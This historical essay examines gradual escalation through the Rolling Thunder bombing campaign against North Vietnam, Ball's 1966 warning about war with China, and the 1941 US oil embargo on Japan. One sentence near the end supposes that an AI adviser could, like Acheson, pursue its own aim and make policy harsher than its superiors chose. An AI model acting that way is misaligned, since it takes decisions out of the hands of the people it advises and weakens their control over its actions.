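In late 1964 officials in Washington planned a programme of "graduated" pressure on the North. According to the Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, it was meant to show Hanoi that the United States was determined, lift morale in Saigon, and make the war more damaging for the North. Most civilian officials wanted the attacks to start small and mount slowly, because they thought the threat of worse attacks would matter at least as much as the damage. For the same reason they wanted to spare the most valuable targets, around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. Destroying these, they said, would "kill the hostage" and leave nothing to threaten.

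The Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy blow from the start and believed it would work. The civilians had much less faith in their own plan for a gradual campaign, and one assessment gave it only "some faint hope" of improving matters. They preferred it because they thought all-out bombing was far more likely to widen the war, and that a slow campaign would let them stop, continue or speed up as Hanoi responded. But a threat of worse to come works only while the other side believes it, so if Hanoi held out, Washington would have to escalate or show that it had been bluffing.

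The sustained bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, grew out of reprisals. On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku, and American aircraft bombed the North in return. After another attack three days later, Washington presented its raids as a response to "continued acts of aggression" in general. The Pentagon's historians say Washington chose this wording to broaden the idea of reprisal "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible" until it covered sustained bombing. Rolling Thunder began on 2 March.

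### The war games of 1964

In early 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department led a group of intelligence officers who studied whether bombing would make Hanoi call off the war in the South. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, the former CIA officer Harold Ford summarises their answer as a qualified no. The group thought Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about keeping its few factories, and would meet escalation with escalation. It also urged officials to decide in advance how far they would go if bombing failed, since they might otherwise struggle to find "a graceful way out". In effect, it was asking them to review the whole series of steps before taking the first. Ford judges that the report had no effect.

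That April the Joint Chiefs' staff ran a four-day war game, SIGMA I-64, to see whether air strikes on the North could keep South Vietnam from collapsing. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes three teams of about fifteen players each, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Ford, who was there, recalls that the game ended without a decision. North Vietnam had been heavily bombed and was still increasing its military pressure on the South. The American side had roughly two options left. It could expand the war and risk China intervening to save Hanoi, or it could back down and lose credibility. Both options had existed before the first simulated raid, when backing down would have done less damage.

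General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game. Senior officials played a second version in September, with a similarly depressing result. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a newspaper report on Robert Johnson's study, describes a game in which General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which answered the bombing by sending more troops into the South. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found that the SIGMA series, which ran from 1962 to 1967, kept predicting a costly quagmire even as the scenarios, rules and players changed.

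The games shook the confidence of Ball and John McCone, the CIA director. In late May 1964 Ball wrote to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to ask why officials were still planning air attacks after a game had shown such attacks to be ineffective (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to the Secretary*). Colleagues had told Ball that the game was crudely played and that the sixty days it covered were too short. He was not wholly satisfied, because nobody had applied the game's lessons to the new plans. He also asked whether officials expected bombing to work, or were proposing it because the present course was failing and they had no other ideas.

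Among the other players, LeMay, McGeorge Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games as useless and biased. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to rational calculation of damage. It is unclear whether the president saw the results. Robert Johnson believed that he probably had, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara's desk.

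The sceptics had reason to doubt the war game, since it showed what some Americans thought Hanoi would do, and sixty days is a short time for a policy meant to work by cumulative effect. But the real campaign lasted more than three and a half years, and Hanoi did not give up.

### A week at a time

Johnson and McNamara controlled the bombing closely and would not approve several weeks of strikes in advance. When the Joint Chiefs submitted part of a twelve-week plan in the spring of 1965, the two men declined to adopt it as a programme. Instead, the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House reviewed each weekly list of targets. According to the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, Johnson and McNamara discouraged longer plans because these might give field commanders too much latitude. The arrangement restrained the commanders, but it also made step-by-step review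 the official procedure, since the people approving targets normally saw one week's targets at a time.

By the middle of 1965 the raids had moved north in stages, past the 19th parallel, then to the 20th, then half a degree further. Pilots who had started with barracks, ammunition depots and radar sites were also attacking bridges, railway yards, oil stores and power plants. Strikes on major targets from the Joint Chiefs' list rose from one or two a week to ten or twelve, and the list grew from 94 targets to 236 by the end of the year.

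The stated purpose of the raids also changed. When they did not persuade Hanoi, officials increasingly described them as interdiction, meaning the disruption of men and supplies moving south. This made it easier to refuse targets near the cities. But disappointing results were an argument for more bombing under either purpose, whether because the raids had been too light to frighten Hanoi or because too many supplies were getting through.

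At the end of 1965, the areas within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi and 10 of Haiphong were still off limits, as was a strip 25 to 30 miles deep along the Chinese border. McNamara had explained the restrictions to Congress that August. He said that bombing the oil stores at Haiphong would increase the risk that China would join the war. Bombing the region's oil and power sites would also mean attacking Phuc Yen airfield and the missiles around it, in "one whale of a big attack" that might bring in Chinese ground troops.

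On 24 December 1965 the United States began a 37-day pause in bombing the North. McNamara had recommended a pause partly to give Hanoi a face-saving chance to stop fighting, and partly to prepare the American public for a larger war if it did not. McNaughton drafted four conditions for not resuming the bombing, including an end to infiltration and to Viet Cong attacks. He admitted that they amounted to "capitulation by a Communist force which is far from beaten". He advised blurring the terms because stating them openly would invite ridicule, although he knew that this would make Hanoi less likely to accept. In July 1965 he had pencilled the word "ratchet" in the margin of a draft to describe Rolling Thunder, including its pauses.

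### Ball's forecast

On 25 January 1966, during the bombing pause, Ball warned in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China, probably in six to nine months. He added that it might also lead to a limited war with the Soviet Union. He called the forecast a personal judgement that he could not prove as he could a proposition in mathematics. In July 1965 he had argued for leaving Vietnam, but in this memorandum he addressed only whether to resume bombing.

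Ball expected the bombing to escalate, however sincerely officials meant to limit it. A sustained bombing programme, he wrote, "acquires a life and dynamism of its own". If bombing was supposed to work by threatening ever more vital targets, the bombers would have to keep moving towards them. More sensitive areas were better defended, so the air force would need to destroy missile sites to protect its pilots, and would then have a larger area of operations to protect. Attacks on missile sites would kill Russians or Chinese, which would push Moscow and Beijing to do more. In the South, a growing American force would probably suffer more attacks of the kind that had started the bombing.

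The raids spread over more of North Vietnam. Ball attached a chart showing the strikes moving closer to the Chinese border and closing in on Hanoi and Haiphong. The Pentagon Papers describe the same trend a little less sharply, recording few strikes in the northeast, where both cities and the main routes to China lay.

Ball then listed the steps still to come: mining Haiphong harbour and destroying the oil stores, power stations and airfields. A senior adviser had already recommended each of them to Johnson. Ball asked how the other side would respond to each one. Mining the harbour would force Moscow either to submit to a blockade, as it had over Cuba, or to retaliate, perhaps in Berlin. Destroying the North's oil stores would invite an attack on those in Saigon harbour, and Washington would then want to retaliate.

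If the Americans bombed the airfields, North Vietnam would probably ask to fly from bases in southern China. The United States could hardly allow fighters to attack its bombers from a safe refuge, and the Joint Chiefs had already asked for permission to pursue them across the border. But bombing the bases in China would very likely mean war. This could happen even if nobody wanted a war with China, and each reaction would have looked reasonable to the officials who ordered it. The military gain would also be small. Ball quoted a six-day-old intelligence paper, which found that attacks on the harbour, the oil or the power stations would not have a critical effect on the fighting in the South.

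Ball thought that Washington did not know, even within wide margins of error, at what point the escalating bombing would bring China into the war. "Unhappily we will not find out until after the catastrophe," he wrote.

### Korea and the evidence of past restraint

Less worried officials made the plausible argument that the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for almost a year, and that China would already have fought if it had intended to.

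Ball replied that Washington had reasoned in exactly this way about Korea. He drew on the work of Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst who had written a book about China's entry into that war. In the summer of 1950 China sent no troops when North Korea needed only one more push to drive its enemies from their last foothold, at Pusan. It did not defend the border between the two Koreas after the Americans landed at Inchon and turned the war around. It let the North's capital fall. By October, American officials had concluded, quite logically, that China would have acted earlier if it meant to act at all, and General Douglas MacArthur told Truman that there was very little chance of intervention. Chinese forces were fighting before the end of the month, and in late November they attacked in mass. (Ball quoted a history that puts more than 100,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea at the time of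 MacArthur's remark, on 15 October. Historians now generally date the main crossing to 19 October, so MacArthur misjudged an army that was about to arrive.)

Ball also thought that China's reasons for staying out had weakened. Until American troops arrived in large numbers, the communists had been winning in South Vietnam and did not need Chinese soldiers. China's restraint during those months was weak evidence of what it would do once its ally was in trouble.

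Some invented numbers illustrate another problem with relying on past restraint. Suppose that a campaign has ten possible steps. There is an even chance that the rival will never fight, whatever happens. Otherwise its threshold is equally likely to lie at any one of the ten steps. The first step then carries a 5% risk of war. If nine steps pass quietly, officials can be 91% sure that the rival will never fight, up from 50%. Yet the tenth step carries a 9% risk, nearly twice that of the first, because if a threshold exists at all, only one place is left for it. The officials would be right to feel more confident about the rival and wrong to think that the next step was safer than the earlier ones. (If the threshold was much more likely to lie among the early steps, the risk could fall instead.)

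Ball's evidence about Chinese intentions in 1966 was weaker. He cited new airfields in southern China, some 350 jet fighters within 200 miles of North Vietnam, the evacuation of women and children from cities, and a radio broadcast that called a test of strength with the United States inevitable. China might have done all of these things merely because it feared an American attack. American intelligence was divided. In December 1965 three agencies estimated about an even chance that China would let North Vietnamese fighters use its bases, or send its own fighters, if the Americans kept bombing near the border. Later that month Richard Helms of the CIA estimated that neither China nor the Soviet Union would actively intervene if the United States attacked North Vietnam's oil.

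The Joint Chiefs used the fear of war with China to argue for heavier bombing. They wrote in January that continued restraint might encourage China to respond gradually and enter the war by miscalculation.

### After the pause

Johnson told Ball by telephone on 26 January that he had read the memorandum. Bombing resumed five days later, but not against spectacular targets. William Bundy had advised starting at a low level and building back up over some weeks, partly because gradual moves seemed less likely to provoke China. Washington was now using salami tactics against Beijing, escalating in small steps that it hoped would not draw a Chinese response, though it did not know how far it could go.

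| Target on Ball's list | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Oil stores | Attacked the main stores from 29 June 1966 |
| Power stations | Attacked the Haiphong plants in April 1967 and the Hanoi plant in May, by which time it had destroyed 87% of national capacity |
| Airfields | Attacked two in April 1967, Phuc Yen in October and Bac Mai in November |
| Haiphong harbour | Left it unmined under Johnson; Richard Nixon ordered the mining in May 1972 |

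Ball's forecast about the bombing was good. Within two years the United States had attacked three of his four kinds of target. The intelligence agencies were also right about the results. A month after the first oil raids the North had lost 70% of its bulk storage, but in September analysts could find no shortage of oil.

His forecast of war was wrong. By October 1966, nine months after the bombing resumed, the airfields, which he had linked most directly to China, were still largely untouched. The Americans bombed them the following year and war still did not follow, so at least one step in the sequence he predicted must not have happened. In August 1967, China shot down two American aircraft that had strayed over its territory, and that did not lead to war either.

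China had already intervened on a large scale. According to HistoryNet, sixteen Chinese anti-aircraft divisions with 150,000 personnel served in North Vietnam between August 1965 and March 1969, while another 170,000 people in engineer units repaired roads, bridges and airfields. American air strikes killed more than 1,100 of them and wounded 4,300. Shao and Zhang caution that earlier studies of Chinese aid are incomplete because access to Chinese sources was limited.

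Going by these dates, Chinese anti-aircraft troops had been in North Vietnam for about five months when Ball wrote his memorandum. He mentioned Chinese engineers and fighter patrols, but the estimate he quoted listed anti-aircraft units only as something China might send later. Chinese and American forces could fight each other over North Vietnam without starting a general war, as long as both governments played down the fighting.

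Beijing had tried to tell Washington what would lead to war. In April 1965 the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to carry a message to Johnson, but Johnson postponed Ayub's visit. At the end of May the foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave the message to Britain's representative in Beijing, who passed it on. The message was that China would not provoke a war with the United States, that it meant what it said, and that it was prepared. If the Americans bombed China, that would mean war without limits.

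The message made one threshold fairly clear but was much vaguer about how far the United States could go inside North Vietnam. HistoryNet reports that Mao Zedong was prepared to send combat units if the Americans invaded the upper part of the country or began bombing southern China. Johnson did neither. He also kept the restricted zone along the border, though he allowed some strikes inside it in 1967.

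### False alarm or averted war

On the simplest reading, Ball raised a false alarm. American aircraft destroyed most of what he had hoped to spare and killed Chinese soldiers in the process, but no Chinese armies intervened. Helms's estimate about the oil raids proved more accurate than Ball's memorandum. Hanoi used the raids to get more aid from its allies.

The other reading is that Johnson avoided war with China by avoiding the actions that would have caused it. McNamara had told Congress that he was sparing certain targets partly for fear of China, and what historians have learned about Mao suggests that the fear was reasonable. Ball's memorandum deserves little of the credit, since the main restrictions predated it. But the restrictions reflected the same worry, and they slowed the campaign enough that the attack on Phuc Yen came almost two years after the memorandum.

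The absence of war with China is consistent both with the reading that China would never have fought over the bombing and with the reading that it would have fought only over things Johnson avoided. Distinguishing them would require rerunning the same two years without the limits. China stayed out when the United States mined Haiphong in 1972, but this was an imperfect test because by then Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their own border, Nixon had visited Beijing, and most American troops had left Vietnam. Even a perfect rerun would settle little, because if Ball was right and his "more than likely" meant a 60% chance of war, there would still be a 40% chance of peace.

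Both readings could be partly true. Ball seems to have underestimated how much damage to North Vietnam China would tolerate. But he may well have been right that American attacks on bases in China would lead to war, as Beijing had said they would. In that case, the escalation he described could have stopped short of war because Washington refused to take the final step of attacking those bases.

A reviewer's warning about what will happen if a series of steps continues is hard to test. If officials listen and hold back, nothing happens, so the warning looks foolish and they find the next one easier to ignore. But a reviewer who counts every quiet outcome as a success can never be wrong, and officials would be right to stop listening to him. Only a record of many such warnings could show how often they are mistaken.

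Ball made his warning easier to check than most by naming the targets and the likely reactions to each, so readers can judge each step separately. But he mistakenly set a deadline of six to nine months from the resumption of bombing, when his argument depended on particular steps, above all attacks on the airfields and then on bases in China. The deadline passed before the attacks on the airfields had properly begun. If he had tied the risk to those steps instead, Johnson would have had a reason to reopen the question in April 1967, when attacks on the airfields came up for approval.

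## US trade restrictions on Japan, 1940 to 1941

The United States began restricting exports to Japan in July 1940. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials had cut off aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel, copper and finally oil, in most cases on the ground that the United States needed the material. These restrictions are the closest historical match for the claim about AI advisers because they closed off Japan's ways out of the conflict, whereas the American steps in Vietnam mostly closed off America's own.

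Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. By 1941 it held China's main ports and much of the north and centre, but it could not win the war and relied on American oil to fight it. *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (Jaeik Ahn, 2024) cites two estimates for 1938 that put the American share of Japan's oil at a little over 70%. President Franklin Roosevelt's government sided with China, but it considered Germany the greater danger and did not want a second war in the Pacific.

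### From export licences to frozen assets

The United States gave notice in July 1939 that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, which left it free to restrict trade from January 1940. The National Defense Act of July 1940 then let the president control exports of anything the country needed for its defence. The sequence below draws mainly on Ahn and on Jeffrey Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009).

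| Date | Measure | Reason at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1940 | Controls on aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher, some grades of scrap and some lubricants | A growing American air force would soon run short of fuel |
| September 1940 | Ban on all scrap iron | Rearmament needed the steel, and Japan had just moved into northern Indochina |
| December 1940 to early 1941 | Controls on iron ore, steel, copper, brass, zinc, nickel and potash, with more items almost every week | Rearmament |
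| 26 July 1941 | Freeze on Japanese assets | Japan's move into southern Indochina |
| 1 August 1941 | Ban on oil fit for aircraft, and a limit on the rest at pre-war quantities | National defence |
| August 1941 | No release of the dollars to buy the oil that was still allowed | A pause to see how Japan reacted |

The argument that the United States needed the restricted materials for its own rearmament was mostly sound. The early controls hurt Japan so much because it needed the same materials to fight a war.

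The rule on gasoline shows how a mild measure can lead to a harsher one. American military aircraft used 100-octane fuel, and the historian Jonathan Utley thinks officials set the limit at 87 octane to protect that supply without harming Japan too much. Japan could still buy 86-octane gasoline, and between July 1940 and January 1941 it bought 3.4 million barrels of ordinary gasoline, about five times the 1939 rate. In June 1941 Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, counted 4.65 million barrels of oil shipped to Japan in eleven weeks, more than in the previous eight months. Ickes used these figures to argue for tighter licensing.

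Japan's talks with the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) about buying more oil failed on 18 June 1941. In July, Japan pressed the French authorities for bases in southern Indochina, from which its forces could threaten the Indies and British Malaya. On 18 July, Roosevelt's cabinet agreed to freeze Japan's assets if its troops moved in. It also agreed to limit oil exports to a fixed quantity and to lower the octane limit on gasoline exports.

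### How the freeze stopped the oil

Roosevelt did not want to stop oil exports to Japan altogether. He told the cabinet on 18 July that doing so could lead Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies and spread war across the Pacific. At the next meeting, on 24 July, he spoke of putting a noose around Japan's neck and giving it "a jerk now and then".

Roosevelt said much the same to the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, that afternoon. Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, took notes, which survive as *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941). Roosevelt explained that he had let oil go to Japan for two years to avoid giving it a reason to seize the Indies. But people in the eastern states were now short of gasoline and could not understand why Japan was still getting it.

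At the cabinet meeting that day, however, Roosevelt had declined to exempt oil from the freeze. Daniel Bell of the Treasury noted that the president wanted a broad order, under which policy could change from day to day without a new order. When Bell asked who would set the policy, Welles said an interdepartmental committee would. Roosevelt needed some arrangement of this kind to tighten and loosen the restrictions as he wanted, but it gave control of them to three officials: Dean Acheson of the State Department, Edward Foley of the Treasury and Francis Shea of the Justice Department.

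A Japanese company now needed two permissions to buy American oil. The export control authorities had to license the shipment, and the Foreign Funds Control Committee had to release frozen dollars to pay for it. The White House (1941) announced on 26 July that the order put all trade involving Japanese interests under government control, but it did not say how much trade the government would allow.

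Over the next month officials made a series of small decisions:

- On 29 July Acheson told the committee that Welles thought the best course for the coming week was to take no action on Japanese applications.
- On 30 July George Luthringer, a State Department economist, proposed a timetable. For two weeks officials would issue no licences and watch what Japan did. For the next two months they would let Japan exchange silk for oil, up to the average quantity of 1935 and 1936. If relations improved, a formal agreement might follow.
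- On 31 July, in *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles reported that the committee was holding applications "for the time being". He recommended a quota on oil at the 1935–36 level, and said that the committee would go on holding oil applications until the export authorities had put the new policy into effect. Roosevelt approved, with the note "SW OK. FDR".
- On 1 August the president's order followed. It limited ordinary oil products to the usual or pre-war amount and promised licences on that basis, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941) told readers in New Zealand.
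- On 7 August the Treasury Department (1941) set out the procedure. The committee would refuse oil applications unless Japan already had an export licence. Officials were also considering whether to release any frozen dollars while Japan still had money elsewhere in the Americas.

Most of these decisions are easy to defend. A new system takes a week or two to settle, and a government that has just frozen a country's money may reasonably ask that country to spend its other money first. The Treasury was similarly cautious about much more ordinary goods, and its pending applications included some for fur waste and pencil slats.

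But together the decisions stopped oil exports to Japan. By 16 August Japan had applied to buy $2.1 million worth of oil and had export licences for $180,000 of it. Acheson reported to Welles that he was blocking even the licensed purchases by refusing to release the money for them. Luthringer's two weeks had passed, and the limited trade he had proposed did not begin.

On 28 August Nomura complained to Roosevelt, with Hull present, that no oil was moving. Roosevelt replied that Japan could still ship oil within its quota. Neither he nor Hull told the committee to release the money. Record thinks Roosevelt discovered the stoppage after returning from his August meeting with Winston Churchill off Newfoundland. Roosevelt had known since 31 July that applications were waiting, but Welles had described the wait as temporary.

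Reviewers who checked each step individually would have had trouble catching this embargo, because much of it resulted from officials not acting. When an official leaves an application unprocessed, superiors have no recommendation to reject.

Britain and the Netherlands had frozen Japanese assets too. The British chancellor told Parliament that he was granting licences only in special cases (Hansard, 1941). On 4 August Acheson told the Dutch that they could decide what to do with their own oil. He said his committee would refuse payment for any cargo they chose to stop, and that Washington had asked an American oil company in the Indies to halt its shipments to Japan. The Dutch, who could not defend the Indies alone, wanted to discuss the political consequences first, but they stopped the oil. In late September the State Department formally told both allies that American oil exports had ceased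 and asked them to keep theirs closed. If Roosevelt had wanted to ease the embargo after that, he would have had to explain himself to two governments that had taken a risk at his request.

### The oil clock in Tokyo

The embargo completely surprised Japan's government and high command, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar Japanese account. They had expected to use their new bases to press the Dutch for oil, and to settle any trouble with Washington by negotiation.

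*Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) reproduces estimates of Japan's oil reserves that the American naval attaché in Tokyo had collected in June. They ranged from 6 million to almost 10.8 million tons, and he thought the higher figure was nearer the truth. A Dutch source put annual use at about 5 million tons of crude oil and 940,000 tons of gasoline. If these are separate quantities, Japan was using roughly half a million tons a month, and the reserves would last 12 months on the low estimate and 22 on the high one. Record writes that they would last 18 to 24 months in normal use, and less if Japan went to war. According to Ahn, imports fell from 5.9 million kilolitres in 1940 to 1.3 million in 1941.

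Japanese planners had more alarming figures. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated 29 July, compared wartime needs with the stocks that the armed forces did not hold. Light oil would last ten days, heavy oil about six weeks, ordinary gasoline two and a half months, and the best crude oil four months. The board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, urged the government to decide at once on a war for resources.

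By mid-August the army and navy had compared four plans for conquering Southeast Asia and chosen one that called for simultaneous attacks on Malaya and the American-held Philippines, followed by a rapid advance to the oil fields. On 8 August, while its staffs were preparing for war, Japan had also proposed that Roosevelt meet its prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe. Ahn suggests that the proposal reassured American officials, since Japan had not attacked anyone and the pressure had brought it to ask for talks. That would have been a natural conclusion, and it resembles the American reasoning about China in October 1950.

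At an Imperial Conference on 6 September, the government and the high command resolved before the emperor to complete preparations for war by about the end of October, according to *The 6th Imperial Conference* from JACAR, Japan's archive of Asian historical documents. If diplomacy had no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", according to *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941 (Tentative Translation)*. *Shift of Emphasis* gives somewhat different deadlines. The first of *The Minimum Japanese Requirements which must be fulfilled* was that America and Britain must not obstruct Japan's settlement of the war in China.

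Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, gave the reasons for Japan's hurry in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (Nagano, 1941). He said that Japan was using up its oil day by day, and that by the second half of 1942 American forces would be too strong to oppose. He admitted that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. If war was unavoidable, he wanted to start it while Japan could still seize the oil fields. Suzuki told the same conference that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use.

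The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, describes the decision as a long and agonising debate "between two repugnant alternatives" and objects to calling it irrational. The 1941 figures support him. Japan's leaders thought their chances, though not good, were better in 1941 than they would be later, and they expected the reserves that made war possible to shrink every month they waited.

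### The temporary settlement and the Hull note

The early October deadline passed without a decision. When Konoe met his senior ministers on 12 October, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, still thought an agreement was possible, according to JACAR. Konoe resigned a few days later, and his war minister, Hideki Tojo, succeeded him.

Between 23 and 30 October a conference of ministers and military chiefs reconsidered the whole policy. Its findings, *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), compare war in December with war the following March. March looked better diplomatically, partly because the Soviet Union would still be recovering from Germany's attack. The high command replied that an offensive would be impossible by March. The participants saw no hope of a quick agreement with Washington and concluded that war should begin by early December. On 5 November an Imperial Conference gave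 the diplomats until the end of the month.

On 20 November Nomura opened the last round of talks. Japan offered a temporary settlement that would roughly undo the events of July. Its troops would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would restore trade, including oil. The American army and navy chiefs, George Marshall and Harold Stark, liked the idea of a truce because they needed time to strengthen the Philippines. Hull's staff drafted a three-month version that allowed Japan a limited amount of oil for civilian use. China protested, Churchill was uneasy, and Hull dropped the draft.

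On 26 November Hull instead gave the Japanese terms for a general settlement, under which Japan would withdraw from China and Indochina and trade would resume. The Hull note, as historians call it, set no deadline and made no threat of war. *From Dialogue to War* reports that early postwar and revisionist writers treated it as an ultimatum, but that historians still disagree about what Hull meant by it. Hull knew that time was short because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. *Magic Background of Pearl Harbor*, a collection of those cables, records that Tokyo had just moved its deadline to 29 November.

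The attack was already in motion before the note, as ships of the Pearl Harbor force had begun leaving their base at Kure on 10 November. But the note ended the last chance that they might turn back, and they attacked on 7 December. Japan also struck Malaya and the Philippines within hours.

Japan's options changed as follows:

| Option | 24 July | 6 September | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on buying American oil | Open, at the price of depending on Washington | Closed in practice, though the quota still existed | Closed |
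| Buy oil from the Dutch | Open for existing purchases; talks on larger ones had failed | Closed | Closed |
| Give up southern Indochina for a settlement | Open, at the price of lost face and lost bases | Perhaps open, if Roosevelt would meet Konoe; it would now look like surrender to an embargo | Closed with the temporary settlement |
| Leave China | Open, at the price of four years' conquests and some 180,000 dead | Open at the same price, and under duress | Open, as the American condition for trade |
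| Wait | Cheap while oil arrived | Fuel for less than a year, by Suzuki's estimate | About seven months left on the same estimate |

The easier ways to settle the dispute were lost first. Roosevelt offered one on 24 July, telling Nomura that if Japan kept out of Indochina, he would try to have every power treat the territory as neutral, like Switzerland. He had thought of this just before the meeting and had not discussed it even with Welles. Nomura said that the need to save face would make this difficult, and that only a very great statesman could reverse course at that point. Two days later, the freeze made any reversal look like surrender. By Welles's account, the offer also left out American oil, though it promised Japan food and raw materials from Indochina.

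Japanese leaders also doubted that giving way would end the pressure, an example of the assurance dilemma. According to a paper for the September conference, the United States was "sure to demand more and more" if Japan made concessions. The United States had imposed the freeze in response to Japan's move into southern Indochina, but by November it was asking Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China as well. Japan's leaders feared that "China" might include Manchuria.

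### Who decided on the embargo?

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt's officials defied him. Irvine Anderson, writing in the 1970s, blamed a "bureaucratic tangle" that thwarted the leaders' wish to keep some oil flowing. Utley agreed that the leaders wanted this, but held Acheson responsible for imposing an embargo on his own authority. Record largely accepts Utley's account. He describes officials who thought Japan would collapse under firm pressure and used their control of licences and payments to apply it.

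Ahn finds it hard to believe that a president who feared a Pacific war would let an assistant secretary bring one closer. Ahn points out that the initial pause came from Welles, that Roosevelt had left oil policy to daily decisions, and that he had approved a letter saying that applications were on hold. On 2 August Hull told a colleague that Japan's loss of oil was "a deserved penalty". A week later Welles told a British official that Washington should not relax the sanctions at all. On this reading, officials moved gradually towards an embargo while watching Japan's reaction, and their superiors tacitly approved.

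Ahn argues convincingly that Acheson did not invent the pause. The evidence that Roosevelt tacitly approved a permanent embargo is weaker. The letter he approved recommended a quota, which would be odd if he meant to end the trade. On 28 August he was still telling Nomura that Japan could use the quota. He either did not know how the committee was treating applications or knew and preferred not to admit it.

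Roosevelt's failure to reverse the embargo afterwards is easier to understand. The record suggests that a reversal might have looked like a retreat, that he may have come to think war was inevitable, or that he needed the support of anti-Japanese ministers for his policy in Europe, but no document settles the question. Loosening the controls would have required a visible decision in Japan's favour, and without one the embargo continued.

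Roosevelt repeatedly warned against cutting off Japan's oil, which fits badly with an older theory that he secretly manoeuvred Japan into attacking. Ahn explicitly rejects the theory, and Pash, in *The China Card*, cites a book by Charles Beard as an example of it. Lehmann (2009) makes a more modest case for deliberate policy, arguing that Washington had been managing its trade with Japan since 1933. But a president's orders on oil could change as they passed through the departments. The Pittsburgh Press (1940) reported in October that Roosevelt had already signed an order stopping oil sales, which the State Department then had to carry out, but no general embargo followed that year.

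Anderson describes policy drift, while Utley describes an adviser who pursued his own aim and made policy harsher than his superiors had chosen. Either could happen with an AI adviser, and Japanese planners tracking their oil supplies in 1941 could not have told which was happening.

### Japan's own part

The strongest counterargument is that Japan eliminated its own alternatives to war. According to *Discussion With Japan 1941*, Hull described Japan's conduct to Congress in January 1941, beginning with Manchuria and its renunciation of the naval treaty. By then Japan had also allied with Hitler. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an Imperial Conference approved the move into southern Indochina and resolved that the possibility of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. Record thinks the embargo amounted to an act of war, but he still calls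 Japanese aggression the root cause of the conflict.

Japan was fighting a brutal war of conquest, and no country had a duty to supply the fuel, which settles most of the question of blame. The American steps may still have helped to bring on the attack. Accepting the risk of a war is different from deciding to start one, and before the embargo Japan's navy had made only a very rough study of a full-scale war against America and Britain. The detailed planning began after the oil stopped.

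American restrictions and Japanese expansion also reinforced each other. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* traces the army's long search for economic self-sufficiency. Japan wanted an empire partly to stop depending on American goods, but fighting for the empire made it need more of them. Each conquest brought new restrictions, which strengthened the argument for seizing a supply that Washington could not cut off.

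Japan might have attacked even without the oil embargo. In October the high command's stated reasons for not waiting until March were mostly about military strength. The Allies were adding some 4,000 soldiers a month in the Philippines and Malaya, and their air strength in the region had grown by a tenth in two months. Japan's navy was about 70% as large as America's in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. These trends would have given Japan a reason to act within the next few years, but the embargo seems to have left it only months. The embargo very probably determined the timing of the attack, and Japan may not have attacked without it.

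Japan had one way out throughout, which was to leave China, and by almost any outside standard it should have taken it. Tojo's government would not accept those terms. Record argues that no great power would have, but that is too strong, since the United States left Vietnam in 1973 and remained a great power. Still, an exit has to be acceptable to the leaders who would use it, so an adviser who counts the exits a sensible government would take will overestimate how many an ambitious one has left.

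### The warnings

In October 1940 Roosevelt told Hull and Welles that cutting off Japan's oil would force it to attack the Indies. In the spring of 1941, US naval intelligence and the export control office each concluded that Japan would have no choice but to seize the Indies if its oil were cut off. Both also found that the ban on aviation fuel was useless, because Japan could refine its own, and that only a complete embargo would exploit its weakness. Their findings could therefore support either a warning against a complete embargo or a recommendation to impose one.

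On 22 July 1941 Stark sent the State Department a study by the navy's war planners. They expected an embargo to lead to an early Japanese attack on Malaya and the Indies, which might draw in the United States, and they advised against imposing one at that time. Three days later Sherman Miles, the acting head of army intelligence, took the opposite view. He wrote that supplies sent to Japan were "worse than wasted", and that withholding them need not distract the country from the main theatre of war.

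By the end of the month some officials thought the danger had passed its peak. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that Washington had kept selling oil to Japan mainly to gain time to rearm. Germany had since invaded the Soviet Union, and if Japan started a war in the Pacific it might now face attack from every side. Bacon thought this made Japan less likely to respond to an embargo by promptly attacking the Indies. Japan did not act promptly, but it went to war four months later.

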